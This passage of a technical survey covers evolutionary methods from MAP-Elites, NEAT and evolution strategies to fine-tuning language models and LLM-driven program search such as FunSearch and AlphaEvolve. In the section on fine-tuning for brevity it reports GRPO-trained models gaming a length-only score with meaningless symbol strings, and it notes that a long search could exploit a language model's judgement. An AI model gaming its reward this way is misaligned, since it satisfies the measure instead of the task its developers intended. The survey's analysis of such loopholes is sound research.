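| 2 | Random | Tall | Heavy | 5 | Enters an empty cell |
| 3 | Random | Short | Light | 2 | Loses to robot 1 |
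| 4 | Child of 1 | Medium | Light | 6 | Enters an empty cell |
| 5 | Child of 2 | Tall | Heavy | 4 | Loses to robot 2 |
| 6 | Child of 4 | Short | Light | 7 | Replaces robot 1 |
| 7 | Child of 2 | Tall | Light | 1 | Enters an empty cell |

The grid then looks like this:

| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Robot 6, speed 7 | Robot 4, speed 6 | Robot 7, speed 1 |
| Heavy | Empty | Empty | Robot 2, speed 5 |

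The program keeps robot 7, the slowest, because it has no competitor in its cell, but discards robot 5, which is four times as fast. The best short robot descends from a medium one, so a search restricted to short robots would have missed this route. In one experiment, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of several high performers and found that the lineages often crossed distant parts of the grid. The search may not have reached the empty cells yet, or there may be no robot that fits them.

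In that experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites did better than three other methods on all four of their measures, and found better single networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune think this is because the problem is deceptive and that algorithm had no way to maintain diversity. A stronger algorithm might have come closer to MAP-Elites, and they call their data preliminary.

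*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) acknowledges that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations. Each added descriptor also multiplies the number of cells. Six descriptors with five intervals each give 15,625 cells, and ten descriptors with ten intervals each give ten billion. Later systems that evolve programs with language models use similar archives.

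Engineers who use MAP-Elites can leave open which kind of robot they want, but they must name the descriptors in advance, and the program maintains variety only in those. In the example, the grid can be full even if every robot in it hops and none walks.

### A robot that recovers from damage

A collection of different solutions is useful when the best one stops working. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues tested this on a robot with six legs and 18 motors. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers. Its score was walking speed, and its six descriptors were the proportion of time each leg touched the ground. They ran MAP-Elites in simulation for 40 million evaluations, which took about two weeks on one computer. The resulting map held roughly 13,000 gaits, filling over four fifths of its 15,625 cells.

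They then damaged the physical robot. It had no sensors to diagnose the damage and no plans for particular injuries. When its speed dropped, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured the result. The program then corrected its predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, if measurement noise is negligible, the correction is

new prediction = old prediction + s · (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait),

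where s is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the map predicts 0.30 m/s for a gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05. For a gait with similarity 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28, the new prediction is 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08. A very different gait with a prediction of 0.24 keeps it and becomes a better choice. The program also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best remaining prediction.

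The median speeds, in metres per second, were:

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg cut to half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The damaged robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to adapt. The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because nobody designed it for a damaged robot. In a fairer test, the same kind of trial-and-error learning searched the 36 numbers directly, without the map, and found no working gait. The choice of descriptors mattered surprisingly little, since results were similar when Cully and colleagues picked six at random from a list of 63.

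The program controlling a robot that limps on after losing a leg searches only for speed, though the robot may look as if it is trying to survive. The program runs the same search on an undamaged robot, and it would pick a gait that wore out the remaining legs if that gait were faster during the trial. People chose speed as the score and decided which gaits counted as different, then left the program to find the gaits and select among them after damage.

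### Minimal criteria and evolving tasks

Engineers can also use minimal-criterion selection, in which a candidate must meet a basic requirement before it can reproduce but gains no further advantage by exceeding it. Kistemaker and Whiteson describe how Lehman and Stanley added this to novelty search by setting a candidate's novelty to zero if it fails the requirement. In the maze without outer walls, an engineer could require robots to finish inside the maze, so that those that wandered off would score zero. Some candidates must be able to meet the requirement, because if they all fail, every score is zero and selection is random.

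In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley applied the idea to tasks as well as solvers. In their system, a network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population of mazes, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The system does not rank the networks or mazes that pass. People no longer choose the mazes or measure how well a network does, but they still set both requirements.

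POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It starts with an easy course and one network that controls a walker, and then repeats three steps:

1. It trains each network on its own course with an evolution strategy.
2. From time to time, it mutates courses whose walkers do well, for instance by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It admits a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and it prefers courses that differ from earlier ones.
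3. It tests networks on each other's courses and replaces a course's network if another does better.

The third step can help a walker escape a local optimum. In one run, a network on flat ground had learned to move on its knees. POET transferred a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When its upright descendant returned to flat ground, it was faster than the kneeling walker. POET also solved hard courses that the same evolution strategy failed to solve when it started on them from scratch. Its inventors no longer chose the courses or their order, but they had fixed the types of obstacle, so POET could widen a gap but could not add a new type of obstacle, such as a door. They had also set the limits for "too hard" and "too easy", and the score for walking.

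When a system can describe a much wider range of tasks, difficulty and novelty are no longer enough to choose among them. Collecting three pieces of wood is a new task for an agent that has collected two, and so is collecting four, but continuing this way produces no interesting tasks. Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune addressed this problem in 2023 with OMNI, which gives a language model a list of tasks that an agent already does well and asks it which other tasks are interesting. Training then concentrates on tasks that the model labels interesting and on which the agent is making progress. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network in response to rewards, so OMNI selects tasks rather than agents.

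In Crafter, a simple game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools, agents trained with OMNI did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by measured progress alone. However, the researchers had added many repetitive variants to the task list themselves, and filtering those out is much easier than recognising a worthwhile problem that nobody has thought of. OMNI's users no longer judge each task, but they write the language model's instructions and decide how to measure success. They must also trust the model's judgement, which is another imperfect measure that a long search could exploit.

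## Evolving neural networks, 2002 to 2026

In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, evolution added neurons and connections to the robots' neural networks during the run, as well as tuning them. The method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), dates from 2002 and works with networks of a few dozen connections. By 2026 researchers were evolving networks with 14 billion weights, but they started from networks already trained by gradient descent and no longer used crossover or added neurons and connections.

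### NEAT

In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) set out to evolve a network's structure together with its weights. The first obstacle was crossover. Hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the outputs, do the same job in whatever order the genotype lists them. If one parent lists three of them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A, one-point crossover produces A, B, A or C, B, C, so each child lacks one of the three neurons that both parents had. Ten hidden neurons can appear in 3.6 million equivalent orders, and parents with different structures are even harder to align.

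NEAT aligns connections from different networks using historical markings called innovation numbers. The genotype lists each connection with its weight, an on/off switch and its innovation number. When a mutation creates a new connection, the program gives it the next number from a global counter, and descendants inherit that number with the connection. Connections with the same number have the same origin, so the program can match them without analyzing what they do.

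Two mutations change the network's structure. One connects two unconnected neurons. The other switches off a connection and puts a new neuron in its place. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1 and the one out of it gets the old weight, so the network behaves almost as before.

Suppose every network starts with connection 1 from input x to the output and connection 2 from input y to the output. A mutation splits connection 1 in network P, creating connections 3 and 4, and another splits connection 2 in network Q, creating connections 5 and 6. If P and Q cross, the child takes each of connections 1 and 2 from a randomly chosen parent and the unmatched connections from the fitter parent. If P is fitter, the child has connections 1 to 4.

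The program also uses the markings to sort networks into species, by the distance

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W.

E is how many connections in one network are numbered higher than any in the other, D is how many other connections are unmatched, and W is the average difference in weight between matching connections. N is the number of connections in the larger network, or 1 if both networks are small. In most experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1, c₃ was 0.4, and the distance limit for belonging to the same species was 3. For P and Q, E = 2, D = 2 and N = 1, so their distance is at least 4 and they belong to different species.

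Species protect new structures, which usually lower fitness until their weights have adapted. NEAT divides each network's fitness by the size of its species before assigning offspring, so each species receives offspring in proportion to its average fitness. For example, if an old species has 90 networks with an average fitness of 10 and a new species has 10 networks with an average of 8, the new species gets 44 of the next 100 places, rather than the 8 or so it would get without the division.

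Finally, NEAT starts without hidden neurons, so the search begins with few weights, and added structure spreads only if it is useful. The engineer therefore doesn't need a penalty on network size like the one Fogel and Fogel used.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a cart that has to balance two poles of different lengths. In the harder version, the network doesn't receive the speeds of the cart and poles. With a population of 1,000, NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations on average to solve it. The best method with a fixed structure needed 169,000, and an earlier method that evolved structure needed 840,000. The fitness function penalised oscillation, because otherwise a controller could succeed by wiggling the cart quickly. In the easier version, NEAT's 3,600 evaluations were not significantly better than the fixed-structure method's 3,800.

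They also removed parts of NEAT and repeated the easier task:

| Version | Evaluations in successful runs | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting structures, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed structure with ten hidden neurons | 30,239 | 80% |

Starting with small networks made the largest difference that this table isolates. The version without species had to start with random structures because new structures would not have survived in it. It should therefore be compared with the row above, and in that comparison the main benefit of species is fewer failures.

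### Estimating a gradient from scores

At OpenAI, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, kept the network's structure fixed and treated its weights as one long list, θ. Their program makes n copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each and scores the copies. It then estimates the gradient and takes a step:

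g = (1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σε_i) ε_i

θ_new = θ + αg

F is the score, ε_i is the Gaussian noise in copy i, σ sets the size of the noise and α is the learning rate. Unlike CMA-ES, which learns the shape of the cloud of samples, this method uses noise with the same spread in every direction.

For example, if F(θ) = −θ², θ = 2, σ = 0.1 and the two perturbations are +1 and −1, the copies have weights 2.1 and 1.9 and score −4.41 and −3.61. Multiplying each score by its perturbation and adding the results gives (−4.41)(1) + (−3.61)(−1) = −0.8. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives −4, which matches the true gradient, −2θ. With α = 0.1, θ moves from 2 to 1.6, closer to the optimum at 0.

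Real perturbations are rarely exactly ±1. Here, a mirrored pair ±ε gives −4ε², which is −1 for ε = 0.5 and −9 for ε = 1.5 but averages −4 over many draws. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that a mirrored pair measures the slope along its own direction exactly whenever the score is quadratic. Other functions give a small error. For F(θ) = θ³, the ±1 pair gives 12.01 instead of 12.

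The method tries to increase the average score over the whole cloud of noisy copies. This average changes smoothly even where the score itself jumps, as in a game that awards either one point or none. The program uses each copy's score once and then discards the copy, however good it was. Only the shared list of weights lasts from one generation to the next, so a copy that scores well affects later generations only through its influence on that list.

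The method is easy to run on many processors at once. Each worker knows the others' random seeds, so it can regenerate their noise and needs only their scores. For a network with a million weights, a worker sends one number instead of a gradient with a million entries. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440, a nearly proportional speedup.

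They also tested it on 51 Atari games against A3C, a reinforcement learning method of the time. With about the same computation, the evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Some of the differences were huge. It scored 11,200 against A3C's 106 on Kangaroo, but 9.5 against A3C's 552 on Breakout. It used about three times as many game frames, but skipping backpropagation cut the computation per episode by about two thirds. In some games, randomly perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, until the researchers changed how the networks normalised their inputs.

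The main drawback is noise in the estimate when there are many weights. If the score is roughly linear near θ, Kaya and Hashemi's formula gives the expected squared error of an estimate from N mirrored pairs as

(d + 1)/N · ‖G‖²,

where d is the number of weights and G is the true gradient. For a million weights and 1,000 pairs, the error is about 32 times as long as the gradient itself. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient on the same data for about the cost of three evaluations.

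Salimans and colleagues reply that the difficulty depends on the problem rather than on the number of weights. Giving a model every input twice doubles its weights but makes the problem no harder, and after a change of settings the algorithm behaves exactly as before. Their larger Atari network did slightly better than the smaller one. Extra weights can therefore be harmless, but only experiments can show how many directions matter in a particular network.

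### Architectures, training settings and learning rules

Other researchers left the weights to gradient descent and evolved the choices that engineers usually make around it. In 2019 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published regularised evolution, a method for designing image classifiers. It begins with 100 random architectures and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 25 architectures at random and pick the most accurate as the parent.
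2. Copy it with one random change, such as a different operation or a different input to an operation.
3. Train the copy by gradient descent and measure its accuracy on images held out from training.
4. Add the copy to the population and delete the oldest member.

The program deletes the oldest architectures because training is noisy. An architecture that scored well through one lucky training run can last in the population only through its copies and descendants. Each of these is trained from scratch, and they are unlikely to all score well by luck.

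Each run trained about 20,000 architectures. A scaled-up winner with 469 million weights correctly classified 83.9% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, slightly more than the best earlier networks. In the same search space, a reinforcement learning method reached a similar final accuracy, and random search did worse.

But people had designed much of the search space. They had fixed the overall pattern of the network, in which small modules called cells repeat, and supplied a short list of operations known to work well. The program only filled in the two types of cell. Also in 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested random search in similar spaces, letting the sampled architectures share weights to save computation. On a language task, their random search reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS, a leading method that searches by gradient.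 On image classification, its error was 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS.

A year later, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight search methods with the average of randomly sampled architectures from the same spaces. Many of the methods barely beat that average, and tricks in the training procedure affected accuracy more than the choice of architecture. Most methods in these comparisons weren't evolutionary, so the comparisons don't contradict Real's result that evolution beat random search. They show that a good search space can leave little for any search to improve. Suppose older networks score 93%, a random architecture from the new space scores 97%, and the winner of a long search scores 97.3%. The search contributed 0.3 of the 4.3 points, and the engineers who designed the space and the training procedure contributed the rest.

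AutoML-Zero, which Real and three colleagues published in 2020, removed much of this human design. Its candidates are programs made of basic mathematical operations, with one part that sets up a model, one that predicts and one that learns from examples. Even for simple tasks, perhaps one program in 10¹² works well, so random search is impractical. Evolution, starting from empty programs, found small neural networks and the rule for training them by backpropagation. Its best program for telling apart pairs of image classes reached 84.1% accuracy on new pairs of classes, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network, which was itself far weaker than the image classifiers of the time. People still chose the operations, the three-part form and the tasks.

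Population-based training, introduced by Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind in 2017, evolves training settings while the networks learn. A few dozen networks train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. From time to time, a network in the bottom fifth copies the weights and settings of one in the top fifth, and the program then raises or lowers the copied settings by about 20%. The learning rate can therefore start high and end low within one run. On DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D games, this method raised an agent's average score from 93% to 106% of the human level. However, because selection favours short-term gains and lowering the learning rate often gives one, the method can lower it too early and hinder later progress.

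### Merging trained models

A fine-tuned model is a trained model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. If two fine-tuned models started from the same base model, engineers can average their weights and often get a working model. If a weight is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, a 3:1 mix of the first and second gives 0.3. Engineers used to choose the proportions largely by intuition.

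In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, merged a Japanese language model with two English models trained for mathematics, each with seven billion weights. They used CMA-ES to choose the proportions of the models in each layer. The fitness function was the share of Japanese mathematics problems that the merged model solved. On a separate test of 250 problems, the merged model scored 52%, whereas the three original models scored between 10% and 30%. Answers counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, which put the mathematics models at a disadvantage.

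CMA-ES worked because it searched over mixing proportions instead of seven billion weights. Nearly all of the merged model's knowledge came from earlier gradient training, and people had picked three models with complementary skills.

### Fine-tuning language models with thirty candidates

Until 2025, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not tune all the weights of a large language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied Salimans's estimate to models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, using only 30 perturbed copies per generation. They report that earlier work on far smaller networks used 10,000 or more, though Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give 1,440 as Salimans's maximum. To save memory, the program stores only the random seeds that generate the noise. It adds the noise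 to the model one layer at a time, tests the model, and then subtracts the same noise.

The main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The baselines were two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. These are some of the accuracies:

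| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The GRPO column shows the better result from two group sizes. All methods evaluated the same number of training examples. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods for each model but used the same evolution strategy settings for every model, so the comparison doesn't look biased in the evolution strategy's favour. The comparison covers only one kind of puzzle.

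Later results suggest rough equality rather than a wide lead. Sarkar and colleagues report performance similar to GRPO's on Qwen models. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues followed Qiu's method in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) and describe it as competitive with GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan report that the two methods match in accuracy in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026).

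Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough. By the formula above, the random part of each update to a model with seven billion weights would be about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Training with so few copies can work only if most directions hardly affect the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few directions, but they haven't tested this explanation.

Moving the weights in directions that don't matter for Countdown may affect other skills. Abdi and colleagues found that the model progressively lost an earlier skill, the only one they tracked, as evolution strategies trained it on Countdown. The weights moved about a thousand times as far as they did under GRPO for the same number of updates, which is what one would expect if most of each update is noise.

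A second experiment by Qiu and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model to answer briefly, scoring each answer only by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer. At similar scores, the evolved model's outputs differed less from the original model's than the GRPO-trained model's did. But the test prompts came from the same kind of task, so they couldn't show whether either model had lost unrelated skills.

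The score in that experiment ignored whether the answer was right. GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and didn't do this in any of its runs. Qiu and colleagues think this is because it optimizes the average score of many models with slightly different weights, so a loophole that works for only one exact set of weights adds little to the average. That would protect only against loopholes that small changes to the weights would close. Averaging would not have stopped Sims's creatures from falling over, because they would still fall after a small change to their weights.

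### EGGROLL and a million candidates

Most weights in a language model belong to large matrices. With ordinary noise, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 16.8 million random numbers for each candidate, and moving these numbers through memory is slow. Sarkar and colleagues build the noise from much thinner matrices:

E = (1/√r) ABᵀ

If the full matrix is m × n, A has m rows, B has n rows and both have r columns. With r = 1, A and B together hold only 8,192 numbers. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026), which applies the method to networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, explains that dividing by √r keeps the noise the same size for any r.

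The larger saving is in computation. For an input x, a layer with weights W must calculate

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx).

In EGGROLL, a method by Sarkar and colleagues, all candidates share the same weight matrix W, so the processor can calculate Wx for an input x across the whole population in one efficient operation, then add a small correction for each candidate. For models with billions of weights, EGGROLL trains about a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies with large populations. Each candidate's change to W is low-rank, but the overall update can have a higher rank because it adds up many different changes.

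When r = 1, every row of E is a multiple of the same row, so the noise from one candidate is still very restricted. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this makes the estimate only 0.098% noisier for a matrix of width 4,096, but they also construct a small function for which EGGROLL with r = 1 moves away from the optimum. In their language model experiments, the size of the noise, σ, which the engineer chooses, mattered far more than r. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70 to 100%.

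Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL mainly on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models that need little memory per answer, which leaves room for more candidates. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, given the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO generated only 64. On a model with seven billion weights, EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a model with 14 billion weights, EGGROLL raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30% after 12 hours on 32 processors. This result has no baseline because GRPO needed too much memory for that model.

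Mirrored pairs need two evaluations for each direction. Kaya and Hashemi instead compare each candidate's score with the average of all the others, which needs only one. At 14 billion weights, this allowed about 523 updates in the 29 hours EGGROLL took to make 200, and accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. With the same number of evaluations, their method halved the squared error of the estimate but made no clear difference to accuracy in 13 of 14 settings. This suggests that the number of updates limits progress on these tasks more than noise does. The comparison is only with EGGROLL, so it doesn't show whether their method beats GRPO.

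### Where gradient training still dominates

All of these fine-tuning runs began with models that had learned language by gradient descent. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from scratch, is much harder for evolution because the model has to learn nearly everything during this stage. Sarkar and colleagues tried pretraining a small six-layer network by evolution, using only 8-bit integer weights and populations of up to 1,048,576 on a single processor. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional network of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation.

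That run took about 180 times as many processor-hours as the baseline, which used plain gradient descent instead of the more effective variants that engineers normally use. Both errors are high compared with those of large language models, which achieve less than one bit per byte on ordinary English text. The experiment shows that evolution can pretrain a small language model when computation is plentiful and data is scarce, but it does not show that evolution is a practical way to train a large one.

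Evolution is more competitive where backpropagation is hard to apply. The integer network has no useful derivatives, and neither does a system in which a language model calls a calculator and is scored only on its final answer. Fine-tuning with evolution also needs no memory for gradients, which matters when a model barely fits on the available hardware. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning is still the usual choice for ordinary fine-tuning. The forgetting that Abdi and colleagues measured also gives engineers a reason to test a model's old skills before they switch to evolution.

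## Language models as the source of variation, 2023 to 2026

Language models can also supply the mutations in an evolutionary search. The candidates are programs, and the model's weights stay fixed. At each step the search software puts a good program into a prompt, the model writes a changed version, and an evaluator scores it. Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this method widely known in 2023, and by 2025 researchers were using it to evolve coding agents that edit their own source code.

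### Edits compared with random mutation

Random changes break most ordinary programs, which is why Ray gave Tierra a special language. Suppose improving a 200-symbol program takes three particular changes, and the program crashes if any of them is missing. A mutation that picks a random position and one of 100 possible symbols makes a given change with probability 1/20,000. Three such mutations make all three changes, in any order, with probability 6/20,000³, less than one in a trillion. A language model can make all three in a single edit because it has learned from a lot of code in which related lines fit together. For example, if it renames a variable in one line, it usually renames it in the others.

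In 2022, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI planted bugs in a short program and compared how often random mutation and a language model trained on software edits could fix it. As they added bugs, the success rate of random mutation fell exponentially, while the language model's fell much more slowly.

Random mutation does not use information about the task, so information about fitness affects the search only through selection. A language model's prompt can include a program's score, its error messages, earlier attempts and an explanation of the problem, so some of this information shapes the offspring before selection.

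A language model's edits are still partly random. The model draws each word from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce many different programs. The search therefore needs an evaluator to identify the good ones. The model also favours techniques that were common in its training data. This saves time if the solution resembles them, but an unfamiliar program may be so improbable that the model never writes it.

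### FunSearch

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested FunSearch on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The goal is to find the largest cap set for a given n. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

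People wrote most of the program that builds the set. It ranks all the vectors with a priority function, goes down the list, and adds each vector that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. FunSearch evolved only the priority function, and the evaluator returned the size of the resulting set. The seed function gave every vector the same priority. If the program breaks ties in numerical order, this produces the 2⁸ = 256 vectors that contain only zeros and ones. Any vector containing a 2 is left out because it completes a triple with two vectors already in the set, one with 0 in place of each 2 and one with 1.

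FunSearch divides its population of programs into islands that evolve separately. For each prompt, it picks an island and draws two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code. The prompt lists them from worse to better, and the language model writes the next function in the series. If the function runs and gives a valid result, it joins the island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. As a result, one early success takes longer to take over the whole population.

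One evolved function built a cap set of 512 vectors for n = 8. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of this size, so a single run of FunSearch would probably have missed it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. On tests with 5,000 items, an evolved rule used 0.68% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.98% for the standard rule of putting each item in the bin where it fits most tightly.

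### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch could evolve only short functions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor for larger programs and compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Evaluating one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors in parallel |
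| Language model | Small; larger ones gave no benefit | Stronger models give better results |
| Scores | One | One or several |

The user writes an evaluator and a complete seed program, and marks the parts of the program that may change. The seed can be very crude, with functions that simply return constants. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent and several other past programs from its database.
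2. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, general instructions, and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes edits. Each one quotes a passage of the parent and gives the text that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It returns promising programs to the database, which combines islands with the grid of MAP-Elites.

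In an example with an image classifier, the model's reply begins with an explanation that the network is too small, then adds three blocks of layers and changes the training method. Two versions of Google's Gemini model write the edits. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster one provides breadth and the stronger one depth.

Evaluating programs can take a lot of computing time, so users can order tests from easiest to hardest and drop a program as soon as it does badly. If 1,000 programs each take a one-minute test and only the best 100 go on to a one-hour test, the total is about 117 hours, compared with 1,000 hours if every program took the one-hour test. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, and AlphaEvolve can add these grades to the other scores.

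AlphaEvolve's users have to do a lot of work before and between runs. Google Cloud's documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, tells them to start with working code that they want to improve on measures they specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up computation on encrypted data, a programmer supplies the instructions, the seed code and the evaluator, and only correct programs with high scores enter the database.

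### Results on open problems

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems where the goal is to find an object with some measurable property. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be optimal. Some improvements were tiny. For example, one task is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlap, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.635.

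Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. The saving compounds because the entries can themselves be matrices. For matrices of width 4,096, or 4⁶, each 4 × 4 method is applied at six levels, so the new one needs (48/49)⁶ times as many multiplications, or about 12% fewer. A computer wouldn't necessarily finish 12% sooner, since additions and memory access also take time.

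Google compared the evolved programs with methods it already used. An evolved scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's data centres. Another program made a matrix operation 23% faster, which cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. In some cases it found a formula that covers all sizes of a problem after working on only a few sizes. For many problems, the evolved program searched for the mathematical object within a time limit rather than constructing it directly. AlphaEvolve could therefore switch search methods as the solution improved.

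These studies show that the method can produce new results, but not how often it would do so on an arbitrary problem. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, worked with Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, and experts' choices about the evaluator and the form of the program affected the outcome. The problems also had to have solutions that a computer could score.

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, so others have built open versions, the best known of which is OpenEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat OpenEvolve and another open system, ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets.

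### Evolving prompts

The candidate can also be a prompt. Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Promptbreeder in 2023. It uses a language model to rewrite the instructions for a task, and scores them by how well a model performs with them. It also evolves the instructions for rewriting. AlphaEvolve has an optional version of this, with a separate database of instructions that the language model has suggested.

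GEPA, by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to read records of what went wrong and write a better prompt. It keeps prompts that are best on at least some examples, much as Pareto selection keeps solutions with different trade-offs. Agrawal and colleagues report better results than GRPO with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Evolving a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only draw out abilities the model already has.

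### What the evolved programs change

A high final score doesn't show how a program improved. To study this, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four open systems on mathematical problems and programming contests. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels matched a person's exactly for about three quarters of a sample.

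The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that redesigned the algorithm or made it more efficient were more likely to help, raising the odds of a better score by a factor of about 1.6. Edits that added an external software library raised the odds by a factor of 3.6, but this figure is less certain because there were only 104 such edits and the automatic labels for that type were unreliable.

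The systems repeated a lot of work. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five steps earlier. Some of these may be short lines that many versions of a program need, but the share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. A typical winning program was only six edits away from the seed on mathematical problems and four on contest problems, so most of the 100 steps went into branches that did not lead to the winner.

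Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method with 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. In one run, evolution reached a score of 0.521, but tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. A language model that rewrites constants one edit at a time is an inefficient substitute for a numerical optimiser such as CMA-ES. But the tuning started from programs that evolution had already improved, so this result casts doubt only on the later steps of a run.

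Researchers reran the prompts that had produced 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program reached 76% of the original's score. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from the prompt's contents, which selection determines, rather than from one lucky edit.

### Comparisons with simpler search

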